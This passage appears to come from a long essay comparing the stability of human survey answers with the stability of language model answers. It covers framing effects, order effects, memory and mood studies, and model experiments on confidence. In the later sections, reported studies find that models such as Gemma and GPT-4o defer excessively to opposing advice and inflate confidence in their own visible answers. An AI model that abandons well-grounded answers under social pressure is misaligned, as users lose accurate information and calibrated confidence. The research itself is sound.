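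Repeating a study on people doesn't remove the difficulty if the results are again averages. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports results for the disease problem from two waves of a survey of over 2,000 people, who rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the certain programme) to 6 (strongly for the gamble). The averages were 2.85 for the gain version and 3.84 for the loss version in the first wave, and 2.83 and 3.76 in the later one. The frame's effect on the group was nearly the same in both waves, but individuals could still have changed their ratings a good deal, as long as the increases and decreases balanced.

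One advantage of group studies is that they provide evidence about people in general. A result for GPT-4.1 describes only that model, and the range from 27 to 79 points across six models is a reason not to extend it to others.

Researchers also disagree about whether one model should count as one respondent. According to a review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), many studies treat a model as a population with varied responses, while others treat it as a single individual whose answers should be stable. If 72% of runs give the same answer, the result is like a divided electorate on the first view and like Mr. Brown's repeated answers on the second. Repeated runs estimate the percentage equally well on both views, but they don't show which view is right or whether the percentage is a credence.

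### How complete is the reset?

Sending a company's server the same text twice doesn't guarantee the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs disagreed 7% of the time even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that one cause is that the server processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts. A different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds as it adds, the order can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025) gives varying batch size, which results from varying server load, as the main reason for the inconsistency.

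The resulting score differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, after which the rest of the reply may differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to these differences. There is no obvious reason for this noise to favour one frame, so comparing many runs of each version should largely average it out.

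Changes to the model itself are a more serious threat. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns users that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time and provides an identifier for tracking such changes. If a researcher ran all the gain versions one week and all the loss versions the next, an update in between could look like a framing effect. Alternating gain and loss versions guards against this. Chandramouli and Gernand recorded which release of each OpenAI model answered, but they reached the other three models through an intermediary, and their logs don't show whose servers handled each request.

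The starting state also includes the company's hidden instructions and any visible ones, so both have to stay the same each time the question is asked. Chandramouli and Gernand found smaller framing effects when models could first read two cards of extra information. However, the instructions for choosing cards also changed the prompt, which they acknowledge may explain part of the reduction.

Resetting a model doesn't remove what it learned in training, which may include the disease problem itself. With extra information available, most of the framing effect that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest the models may have recognised a familiar problem or reacted to the mention of deaths, but they didn't test which. The same difficulty would arise with a person who had read about the experiment in a psychology course,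 because erasing only their memory of the interview wouldn't remove what they had learned in the course.

Saved memories can undo the reset. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system that retrieves its own earlier conclusions when it is asked the same question again, unless someone clears the stored memories first. A reworded question may well retrieve them too. If someone gives both versions of the disease problem to an assistant with this kind of memory, the second answer may depend on the first, as it might with a person.

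## How memory and bodily state change people's answers

A person's memory and bodily state carry over from one question to the next. Memory sometimes keeps the person's answers steady, but question-order effects also depend on it, since a question that someone has completely forgotten is unlikely to affect how they answer the next one.

### When the first question stays in mind

In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their government should admit Communist reporters from other countries and let them send home the news "as they see it". When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it came after a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, which most respondents supported, 73% said yes. Knäuper, Schwarz and colleagues (2007) suggest in *The Perils of Interpreting Age Differences in Attitude Reports* that the question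 about American reporters made people aware of the principle of press freedom, which they then applied to both sides.

The two groups differ by 37 points. If the groups were alike, at least 37% of respondents would have answered differently had the interviewer used the other order. The same reasoning gave the minimum of 50% for the disease problem.

Memory made these people more consistent in one respect, because they treated both countries' reporters alike. But it also made their view of Communist reporters depend on the previous question. It isn't obvious which order gives the better measure of what they thought. Those who had just answered the question about American reporters had a relevant principle in mind, so their opinion of Communist reporters may be more considered.

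With Schuman and Presser's abortion questions, the earlier question lowers support instead. Knäuper and colleagues attribute this to people comparing the two reasons for an abortion. Most people see a serious defect in the baby as a strong reason, and a married woman's wish to have no more children seems weaker beside it.

Both explanations assume that people still have the first question in mind when they answer the second. Working memory, the ability to hold some information in mind while processing other information, declines with age, so Knäuper and colleagues predicted that older people would show smaller order effects. They first tested this with data from an August 1979 telephone survey of 777 people in the Detroit area, in which Schuman and Presser had varied the order of the abortion questions.

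Among respondents aged 18 to 54, 69.1% supported abortion for the married woman when that question came first and 49.6% when it came second. Among those aged 55 and over, support was 63.0% and 48.2%. Among those aged 65 and over, it was 48.6% and 50.0%, so the order made almost no difference. But this last group had only 65 people. If about half of them answered in each order, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 24 points, so the effect could be as large as in younger people.

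The pattern could easily mislead pollsters. A pollster who asked about the married woman first would conclude that people over 65 were about 20 points less supportive of abortion than people under 55, while one who asked about the defect first would find no difference between the age groups.

### Testing working memory directly

Knäuper and colleagues then tested 82 younger adults (average age 29) and 165 older adults (average age 75) with similar levels of education. To measure working memory, the researchers read out short sequences of sentences. Participants answered a question about each sentence after hearing it, and at the end of the sequence they wrote down the last word of every sentence. The sequences grew from one sentence to six, with three attempts at each length, for a maximum score of 18. The younger adults averaged 11.9 and the older adults 5.8. The researchers then split the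 older adults at the middle score into a higher working memory group, which averaged 8.6, and a lower one, which averaged 3.0.

Everyone answered the two abortion questions and another pair about labour disputes. The labour questions were whether workers and unions have a right to strike when wages and conditions don't suit them, and whether businessmen have a right to shut down their factories and stores when labour conditions and profits don't suit them. Half of each group answered each pair in one order and half in the other. The table shows the percentages who said yes to abortion for the married woman and to the businessmen's right to shut down.

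| Group | Abortion, asked first | Abortion, asked second | Shutting down, asked first | Shutting down, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 92.9 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 71.0 |
| Older adults, higher working memory | 69.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 67.4 |
| Older adults, lower working memory | 64.1 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 53.8 |

Question order changed the younger adults' answers by 25 points on abortion and 21 points on shutting down. The changes were 19 and 28 points for older adults with higher working memory, but 6 and 2 points for those with lower working memory, and chance could easily have produced either of these smaller changes. Both effects nearly disappeared in the same group, even though the first question lowers support for abortion and raises support for the businessmen.

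This is better evidence than the 1979 survey, but it has limits. Only about 40 people answered in each order, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in the lower group. The difference between the two older groups was fairly clear for shutting down and borderline for abortion. The lower group was also nearly six years older on average, and Knäuper and colleagues acknowledge that working memory is correlated with speed, reasoning and other abilities. One of those other abilities might be responsible for the difference.

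People with poor memory can still be swayed by context. In an earlier analysis of 14 survey experiments, Bärbel Knäuper studied the order of response options rather than the order of questions. Respondents tend to favour the last option an interviewer reads out. This effect averaged 31 percentage points among people aged 65 and over, compared with 14 points among younger people. In one telephone survey about whether divorce should be easier, more difficult or stay as it was, more than 61% of the older respondents chose "more difficult" when they heard it last, but only 32% did when it was the middle option. Among people under 55, the figures were 36% and 31%.

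Knäuper and colleagues attribute both patterns to the same limit on memory. An older person on the telephone has trouble keeping the earlier options in mind while choosing, which gives the last option an advantage. That person may also no longer have the previous question in mind, so it has little influence on the answer.

This also counts against the idea that older people resist order effects because they have firmer opinions, since firmer opinions should protect them from both kinds of effect. Knäuper and colleagues add that attitudes seem to strengthen only until about the age of 50 and then weaken, and that attempts to show that well-established attitudes are less susceptible to context effects "have consistently failed". If that is right, it affects the comparison with models. Anyone who argues that context effects in people are harmless because a strong, lasting attitude underlies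 their varying answers would have to explain why people with stronger attitudes vary just as much.

### Order effects that proved small

Some well-known order effects have turned out to be much weaker than the ones above. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) discusses a 1988 experiment in which Fritz Strack and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their dating and with their life as a whole. The two answers agreed much more closely when the dating question came first, as if people were then basing their overall judgement on their dating. But when Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi repeated this kind of study, they did not find the large differences, and they found only small ones when they analysed the combined evidence.

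Their explanation is that important parts of life, such as health or a relationship, are usually on people's minds anyway, so a question about them adds little. A question may bring unimportant parts to mind, such as local public transport, but people don't consider them relevant to their satisfaction with life. In both cases, what a person already knows and cares about limits the influence of the previous question. The question about reporters may have had a larger effect because few Americans would have been thinking about press access to Russia before the interviewer raised it.

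Lucas also reports an exception that Angus Deaton found in Gallup polling data. People reported moderately lower life satisfaction after answering questions about politics, but one question that turned their attention back to their own lives was enough to eliminate the effect. Survey researchers often put unrelated questions between related ones, hoping to do the same. This would make little sense unless the effect depended on what was still in people's minds.

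### How well people remember their own answers

Memory can also make answers more consistent, because a person who recalls what they said can say it again. In *Memory Effects*, Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023) measured how often people can do this. Participants in an online survey in Germany in November 2018 began by answering two questions about the environment on scales from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes later, after questions about political parties and the European Union, they saw the two questions again. This time they had to say whether they remembered their earlier answer, then repeat it or give their best estimate. The analysis covered 3,711 answers from 1,858 people.

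People claimed to remember their answer in 84% of cases, and they reproduced it exactly in 61% of all cases. Picking a number at random would succeed only 9% of the time. But people can also reproduce an answer without remembering it, because someone whose opinion hasn't changed after 20 minutes can work out the answer again and arrive at the same number. To separate this from memory, Rettig and colleagues compared people who said they didn't remember their answer with those who claimed they did. The first group still reproduced their answer in 44% of cases, compared with 64% for the second.

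The 20-point difference gives a rough estimate of how much memory adds. People claimed to remember 84% of their answers, so memory accounts for about 17 matches in every 100 answers (0.84 × 20). Stable opinions and lucky guesses would account for the other 44 of the 61 matches.

The estimate assumes that people who remember their answers would otherwise have been no more stable than people who don't, and this may be wrong. Those who chose 0 or 10 claimed to remember in 96% of cases and were right in 85%, while those who chose a number in between were right in 56%. People with extreme views may both hold them more firmly and remember them better, although the ends of a scale may simply be easier to remember. If firmer views partly explain why the people who remembered gave more stable answers, memory contributed less than 17 points.

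A third of the participants answered a question that comes close to asking for a credence. They rated how likely they thought it was that buying environmentally friendly products, or using less power, would help the environment. An 8 on this scale resembles a credence of 0.8, although people may not have treated the numbers as probabilities. People reproduced these answers 53% of the time, compared with 64% for questions about what they found acceptable and 65% for questions about what they did. Memory also seems to have helped less with the likelihood questions. Those who said they remembered their answer reproduced it in 54.5% of cases, compared with 44.4% for those who didn't, a gap of only 10 points.

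In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) gave participants in this survey the same test four months after their original answers. People claimed to remember their answer in only 31% of cases. They reproduced 29% of answers exactly, with a rate of 34% when they claimed to remember and 27% when they didn't. Repeating the calculation above, memory contributed about 2 in every 100 answers, down from 17 after 20 minutes. Yet people who didn't claim to remember still did much better than chance, and when they missed, they were most often only one point away. Opinions stay roughly the same over several months mostly for reasons other than people remembering what they said.

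People can also be wrong when they feel they remember an answer. Those who claimed to remember their answer after four months were more often exactly right, but also slightly more likely to be wrong by five points or more. Over longer periods, people may remember their past opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. Rettig and Struminskaya cite research in which people described the attitudes they had held more than ten years before. Those who now had a more favourable attitude towards homosexuality tended to report, falsely, that their earlier attitude had been more favourable too.

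Both surveys asked people the second time for their old answer, not a fresh opinion. They therefore show that people could often repeat themselves if they wanted to, but not how often they would. Rettig and colleagues say that this needs more research. They are wary of repeated answers because survey methods often assume that each answer is independent of the last, as Mr. Brown's would have been if his brain had been washed. If people repeat themselves, a question looks more reliable than it is and researchers miss real changes of mind.

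A study that did ask for a fresh answer suggests that people repeat their earlier answers only to a limited extent. Lucas and two colleagues had people rate their satisfaction with life twice in a one-hour interview. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.62, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 that the ratings were unrelated. The same people had also given ratings in previous years, and both new ratings correlated with those at between 0.40 and 0.50. People's ratings therefore changed considerably within an hour, even though their memory and bodily state carried over, and much of the agreement between ratings remained when they were years apart. The questions in between had no major effect, which suggests that most of the change within the hour came from the imprecision of a single rating.

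### Answering both versions of a problem

Some researchers have given both versions of a framing problem to the same people, which lets them see who changes their answer. Memory affects the result of this design because a participant who recognises the second version as a rewording of the first can repeat their earlier answer.

*The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) discusses experiments that give each person differently framed versions of the same problem. It reports that researchers have long assumed that people who discover the purpose of such an experiment will override their initial response and make coherent choices. Researchers therefore try to disguise the connection between the versions, for example by putting other tasks between them. This approach assumes that remembering the earlier version makes people's answers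 more consistent and so hides the frame's effect.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, provide evidence that answering consistently is different from being unaffected by a frame. They measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out hard thinking. In one study, each participant saw one version of several problems, and half had to justify their choices. The framing effects were substantial, and more thought did not reduce them. In a second study, participants saw both versions, and those with a high need for cognition answered more consistently than those with a low one. They were just as susceptible to a single frame, but better at following the principle that description shouldn't matter once they could see that it applied.

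The disease problem shows how large the difference might be. Suppose every student had answered both versions, recognised the second as the same problem and repeated their first answer. Then 72% of those who started with lives saved would have chosen the certain option in both versions, compared with 22% of those who started with deaths. A researcher who only counted contradictions would have found none, even though the first frame would have had its full effect on everyone's answers.

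In this example, memory keeps people's answers consistent, but the answer they stick to still depends on which wording they saw first. People who see both versions can notice the repetition and correct for it, which a model can't do when it receives each version in a separate conversation. The rate at which these people contradict themselves is therefore a poor standard for judging the model.

People may also see both versions, answer them differently and not think they have made a mistake. Frisch points out in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* that the term "framing effect" assumes people would agree that the two descriptions are equivalent, and she designed a study to test this. If someone reads "200 people will be saved" as meaning that at least 200 will live, and "400 people will die" as meaning that exactly 400 will, they have answered two different problems. Different answers conflict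 with a person's own view only if they accept that the versions describe the same facts, and someone who has seen both versions can say whether they accept this.

### Knowing without remembering

So far, memory has mostly meant a record of recent events, such as hearing a question or giving an answer. Psychologists call memory for particular events episodic and distinguish it from semantic memory, which is general knowledge. People have both kinds of memory about themselves. Someone may remember shouting at a colleague on Tuesday and separately know that they are bad-tempered.

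Lucas describes a theory from Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore about what information people use when they report their feelings. People can look inward to report how they feel now. To report how they felt recently, they try to recall what happened. The further back the question goes, the more they rely on general beliefs about how they usually feel in such situations. If this is right, a person who could no longer recall any events could still answer some questions about past feelings.

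Researchers can test this in patients with amnesia. The psychologist Endel Tulving studied a man known as K.C., whose brain injury in a motorcycle accident had left him unable to recall any event from his life. K.C. could still judge which personality traits described him. His judgements were consistent between sessions and agreed well with his mother's description. The accident had changed his personality, and his judgements matched the new one. He had learned what he was now like without being able to remember anything he had done.

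Stanley Klein and colleagues studied a student who temporarily lost her memory of her recent past, including her time at university, after a head injury. She rated what she was like at university twice, once during the amnesia and once after her memory returned. The two sets of ratings agreed about as closely as those of students without amnesia who did the task twice, so losing access to the events had done little to change her description of herself.

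These are single patients, and judging one's own personality differs from having a credence about an election or a disease. But the cases show that a person can give stable answers on at least one subject without remembering the events behind them or any earlier answers. This fits the survey results, in which people who had forgotten their answer from four months before often came close to it anyway. So a lack of episodic memories doesn't by itself show that someone has no settled view. The same should apply to a model in a fresh conversation, unless it differs from a person in some further way that matters here.

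Unlike a language model, K.C. also had the same living body from one session to the next. The amnesia cases separate knowledge from memory of events, but they can't show whether keeping the same body contributes to stable answers.

### Mood and satisfaction with life

Mood is the part of bodily state that researchers have tested most directly as an influence on survey answers. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suspected that people asked about their life as a whole take a shortcut and answer based on how they feel at that moment. In *Mood as Information* (2003), they look back on how they tested this.

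In the first experiment, 61 students described a happy or a sad event from their own lives in vivid detail, to put them in a matching mood. They then rated their happiness and satisfaction with life. They did this in a small, dark, soundproofed room built for hearing experiments with monkeys. Schwarz and Clore told some of the students that the room had made earlier participants feel tense and depressed, told others that it had made people feel elated, and told the rest nothing about its effect on mood.

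Schwarz and Clore used the story about the room to compare two explanations. Describing a sad event might lower satisfaction by bringing other sad events to mind, which people then consider when judging their life. If so, blaming the room for their mood shouldn't help, because the sad memories would still be there. Or people might treat the bad mood itself as a sign that their life is going badly. Then blaming the room should help, because they would no longer take the mood as evidence about their life. Sad students reported less satisfaction, but not when they could blame the room. Students in a good mood gave similar ratings whatever they had heard about the room.

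In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. Again, people seemed to stop using a bad mood as evidence about their lives once they noticed what might have caused it.

If these results were reliable, bodily state would be a serious problem for anyone trying to measure opinions, because a questioner who didn't know the weather would miss a large influence on the answers. Simonsohn calculated the gap between sunny and rainy days in the original study as 1.7 points on a 10-point scale. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) cites a smaller gap, about 1.5 points, between people who married in the past year and people who lost a husband or wife.

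### What happened when researchers repeated the mood studies

Simonsohn presents that comparison as a reason to doubt the result. Weather can affect satisfaction here only by affecting mood, and other research suggests that its effect on mood is tiny. Lucas makes the same point about the mood experiments as a group. Suppose that describing a sad event lowers people's mood by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average), and that this change in mood lowers satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. Describing the event should then lower satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. In the published studies, however, the effect on satisfaction was typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, as large as or larger than the usual effect of such methods on mood.

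Small samples could explain this. Stevie Yap and colleagues, whose work Lucas reviews, found that studies of mood and life satisfaction averaged only 11 participants per condition. With so few people, results vary widely by chance, and only a very large difference counts as statistically significant. If journals mainly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large, even if every researcher was honest and careful.

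Yap and colleagues carried out nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most found no significant effect of mood on satisfaction. The average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average in the earlier studies. In the original weather study, where a standard deviation was about 1.7 points, this would be roughly a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale.

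Later studies have also found little support for the weather result. In an Australian household survey with about 90,000 observations, the effect of weather on life satisfaction was close to zero. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) examined the answers of more than 1 million Americans over five years and found that most daily weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction.

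These surveys differ from the 1983 study in ways that might matter. Schwarz and Clore picked the first two sunny days after a long grey period, when students came outside to play Frisbee, whereas the surveys used ordinary days throughout the year. But Simonsohn notes that people in the original study were unusually unhappy on the rainy days rather than unusually happy on the sunny ones. Those rainy days came several days into a rainy spell, so they resembled the days before them. Lucas and Lawless also looked separately at days with unseasonable weather and found no larger effect.

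Schwarz has objected that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, not about weather, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. This is a fair reason not to treat the surveys as tests of his theory, and Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be true. The objection is weaker against the nine replications, which set out to test the effect of mood itself. Their results are consistent with people using mood as information, but not with mood making much difference to what people say about their lives.

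Studies using other questions and methods mostly found similar results. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that put most participants in a good or bad mood without much changing how alert or excited they were. The mood had little or no effect on what they reported about their work, health and personality. Answers to a few items, including job satisfaction and support from co-workers, did seem to shift, but with so many items, some were likely to shift by chance. In another study that Lucas describes, Michael Eid and Ed Diener measured mood and satisfaction several times over three months and found that people's moods fluctuated considerably while their satisfaction did not.

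There is some evidence on the other side. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024) reports a study that repeatedly asked people about their feelings and their satisfaction in daily life, and found that the two tended to rise and fall together. It concludes that people most likely use their current feelings when they judge their satisfaction. But the study didn't manipulate feelings, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out a common source. For example, a good day at work could easily improve both someone's mood and their view of their life, without the mood affecting the view.

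Even the direction of a mood effect may depend on the question. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on mood and judgement, describes an experiment in which participants spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their overall well-being higher but their own housing lower, perhaps because their dormitory seemed worse by comparison. This was one of the older studies in the line of research that Lucas considers unreliable, so the result may not hold up. If it does, a questioner who knew a respondent was in a good mood still couldn't tell whether to adjust the answers up or down.

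### Does the body anchor answers?

A person's body can plausibly keep their answers about their own life steady. Lucas expects satisfaction to be fairly stable in the short term because most people's income, marriage, job and health are fairly stable too. Someone with a lasting illness has much the same reason to be dissatisfied this week as last week. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* notes that judgements of well-being are fairly stable over time, which is hard to explain if people base them only on whatever happens to be on their minds.

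But in these cases the body steadies the answer because the question is partly about the body. A change in health would be new information about the respondent's life, so it should change the answer. None of the mood experiments suggests that having a body makes someone's confidence in an unrelated claim more stable. It is hard to see how good health could keep a person about 90% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, except by keeping their brain working well enough to remember.

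Changes in bodily state can also alter people's answers to questions that have nothing to do with their bodies. The replications suggest that mood has only a minor influence, at least on answers about satisfaction with life. They don't show how much hunger, pain or lack of sleep might matter, since mood is only part of bodily state.

An interviewer knows which questions they have asked, so they can vary the order and measure how it affects the answers, as Schuman and Presser did. But the interviewer doesn't know what the respondent read that morning, whom the respondent argued with or how they slept. If a person gives one answer on Monday and another on Thursday, any of these might be the reason, and transcripts of both interviews wouldn't show which. The person may not know either. In Schwarz and Clore's account, a mood affects people's answers when they haven't noticed where it came from.

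## What a model does when its earlier answer is hidden or shown

A researcher can edit the text of a conversation to remove a model's first answer before asking the next question. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to find out how much a model's second answer depends on whether its first is still in the text. They point out that measuring a person's confidence in a choice always leaves the person with a memory of it.

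### The two-turn experiment

In the first turn, the model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Kumaran and colleagues recorded its answer and the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b". They then wrote a second prompt that repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or put "xx" in its place. In the notation introduced earlier for models, the two versions are

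answer shown: answer2 ~ p(answer | w, q1 + answer1 + q2)

answer hidden: answer2 ~ p(answer | w, q1 + "xx" + q2)

Replacing the first answer with "xx" therefore removes it completely.

The new text, q2, described advice from a made-up second model and told Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, that it could change its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, with its content also replaced by "xx". The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as one of six figures from 50% to 100%. Gemma answered 2,000 questions once in each of 36 conditions, which combined two displays (first answer shown or hidden), three kinds of advice and six accuracies.

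The model's raw probabilities were too extreme to serve as confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues recalculated them at a temperature of 3.3. They had chosen this temperature using other questions, so that confidence would be close to accuracy. In the earlier two-token example, it would turn a probability of 0.88 into a confidence of 0.65. They used it only to measure confidence, and the software still drew the answers at a temperature of 1.

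Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21.

The comparison is clearest with neutral advice, because the second prompt then contains no new information about the city. Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was shown, but the published averages imply that it changed about 12% of its answers when they were hidden. Kumaran and colleagues attribute these changes to random sampling and to the model's sensitivity to small differences in the prompt. They ran each question once per condition, so their figures don't separate the two causes.

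They also compared the model's final confidence with what Bayes' rule would give. If the model starts with confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy r recommends the other option, its confidence should become

p_new = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

For example, a confidence of 0.8 should fall to 0.63 when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, and stay at 0.8 when the advice is neutral. The overconfidence score is how far the model's final confidence exceeds the correct figure, on average. With neutral advice, Gemma's score was 0.001 when the prompt hid its earlier answer and 0.210, or about 21 percentage points too confident, when the prompt showed that answer.

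Seeing its earlier answer gives a model little information that it couldn't work out again, because it has the same question and the same weights. Treating that answer as evidence therefore does little to justify the increase. Doing so can be reasonable for a person who remembers an answer but has forgotten the reasons for it.

### How the other models compared

Kumaran and colleagues ran the experiment on four more models, with 500 questions per condition for most and 150 for OpenAI's o1-preview. They gave the OpenAI models harder questions, with the two latitudes closer together, so that all the models in the table would get roughly 75% to 80% right. OpenAI doesn't release o1-preview's token probabilities, so there are no confidence figures for it.

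| Model | Fall in changed answers when shown (percentage points) | Rise in confidence when shown | Overconfidence with neutral advice, hidden | Overconfidence with neutral advice, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.21 | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 0.20 | −0.079 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 0.14 | −0.154 | 0.136 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | – | – | – |

Showing the answer made all four models keep it more often, but only the smallest scored nearly perfectly with the answer hidden. GPT-4o became about 15 points less confident in its first choice when "xx" replaced it, although it had received no evidence against that choice. The model also reads the "xx" and the offer to change its answer, which may have suggested that something was wrong. Hiding an answer this way is therefore not quite the same as never having asked the question.

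The fifth model, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, performed near chance on latitudes, so Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8 instead. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), and they did not analyse this model further.

Kumaran and colleagues published a version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but none of these models is newer than early 2025. Their makers have since released much more capable ones, and the size of the effect could be quite different in those.

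### Why a visible answer sticks

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that the model does not simply copy the letter it sees. They used a task the model always gets right, deciding which of two two-digit numbers is even, and in one condition replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases and its own in 8.8%. If it had copied without processing the question, the two rates should have been about the same.

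This rules out blind copying, but the task was very easy. The experiment measures confidence as the probability of a letter, so even a mild tendency to repeat letters would raise it. That tendency could affect a question about an obscure latitude but be too weak to change the answer when a number is obviously even.

A different control is more convincing on this point. Kumaran and colleagues used the latitude questions again but told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The model changed that answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't, so seeing the answer no longer had any clear effect. If the model simply had a habit of repeating letters, seeing the answer should have had the same effect no matter which model was said to have given it.

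They also considered whether models simply rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. They listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities with four-letter names in the prompt, so that the relevant facts were in the context too. The model still changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was shown (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because it gave that answer itself. They call this choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

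Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the closest later test, reported in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave multiple-choice questions to six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They placed a candidate answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's part, for every model and every measure. The average difference was 0.158 for the probability of the word "true", 0.181 for stated percentages, and 0.268 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high".

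Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented all four options of each question in turn as the model's own reply, although the model hadn't chosen them. Since one option in four is correct, average confidence across the options should have been 0.25 wherever the answer appeared. The increase therefore can't come from having worked the answer out, because placing an answer in the model's turn was enough to produce it. A researcher can make an answer look like the model's own by moving a line of text. A person might also be persuaded that they had said something they hadn't, but the researcher would first have to create a false memory.

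The experiment isn't an exact replication. Every condition shows an answer, so part of the gap could come from models giving less weight to users' answers rather than more weight to their own. The effect also varied widely. For stated percentages, the increase was 0.354 in the larger Qwen3 model and 0.015 in the larger Llama model.

### What agreement within a conversation is worth

GPT-4o's results show most clearly why this matters for attributing credences. With neutral advice, it changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. The questions had two options, so tossing a coin each time would change half the answers on average.

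If a user asks GPT-4o to choose between two latitudes and then asks it to reconsider without offering new evidence, the model will almost certainly repeat its answer. It may do so because it has a stable leaning towards that answer, or because the answer is still in the text, even if the model could easily have given the other one at first. The repetition does little to distinguish these explanations. Hiding the first answer before asking again is more informative, because only a model with some stable leaning towards an option should return to it well above half the time.

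Something similar may be true of people. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment by Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon in which participants watched a field of moving dots and chose between two descriptions of their direction. When participants then estimated the exact direction, the choice they had just made strongly biased their estimates. The research on memory for earlier answers also suggests that a person who gives matching answers in an interview may be keeping to a commitment.

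A model can change its earlier answer even when that answer is visible. When an adviser recommended the other option, GPT-4o changed its answer in 87.9% of cases with the answer hidden and 83.8% with it shown. Gemma 3 12B was more resistant, changing 85.0% of hidden answers but only 39.2% of visible ones.

Some of these changes are reasonable, because another model's opinion can be evidence. By Bayes' rule, the model should switch whenever the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. But Gemma switched far too readily. With its answer hidden and an adviser described as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77. With an adviser described as 70% accurate, that threshold was 0.96, when it should have been 0.70. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting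 advice moved it about the right amount.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But they argue that deference alone can't explain the results, since a deferential model should also overreact to advice that agrees with it. How readily a model changes its answer within a conversation depends partly on the text in that conversation, so it is a poor guide to how confident the model would be without that text.

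### Getting the same answer again

An alternative is to ask the question in separate conversations and see whether the model gives the same answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares answers from a DeepSeek model and a Sonnet model with three further answers generated independently. All three supported the wrong answer in four of the nine DeepSeek errors the researchers examined and in two of the eight Sonnet errors. In one case, the model kept naming the wrong boxer.

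Agreement is therefore an unreliable sign that an answer is true, but it can still be a sign of a stable opinion, since people have settled false beliefs too. When a model names the same wrong boxer in several independent runs, the mistake must come from its weights and the question, because it has no earlier reply to copy.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly but report different levels of confidence in it. In the same paper, rewording the request for a confidence rating without changing its meaning moved the rating across 0.8 for between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers. Someone who acted only on answers rated at least 0.8 would therefore treat some answers differently because of the wording. Repeated answers can't settle whether the model has a particular credence, so two groups of researchers have instead tested whether its confidence in one conversation fits its behaviour in another.

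### Asking for a probability and a decision separately

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a model a description of a patient and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate context window, they give it the same description and ask for a decision, such as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or abstaining. Both runs use the same weights, but the second does not include the probability from the first. They separated the questions because asking people about their beliefs can affect what they do next.

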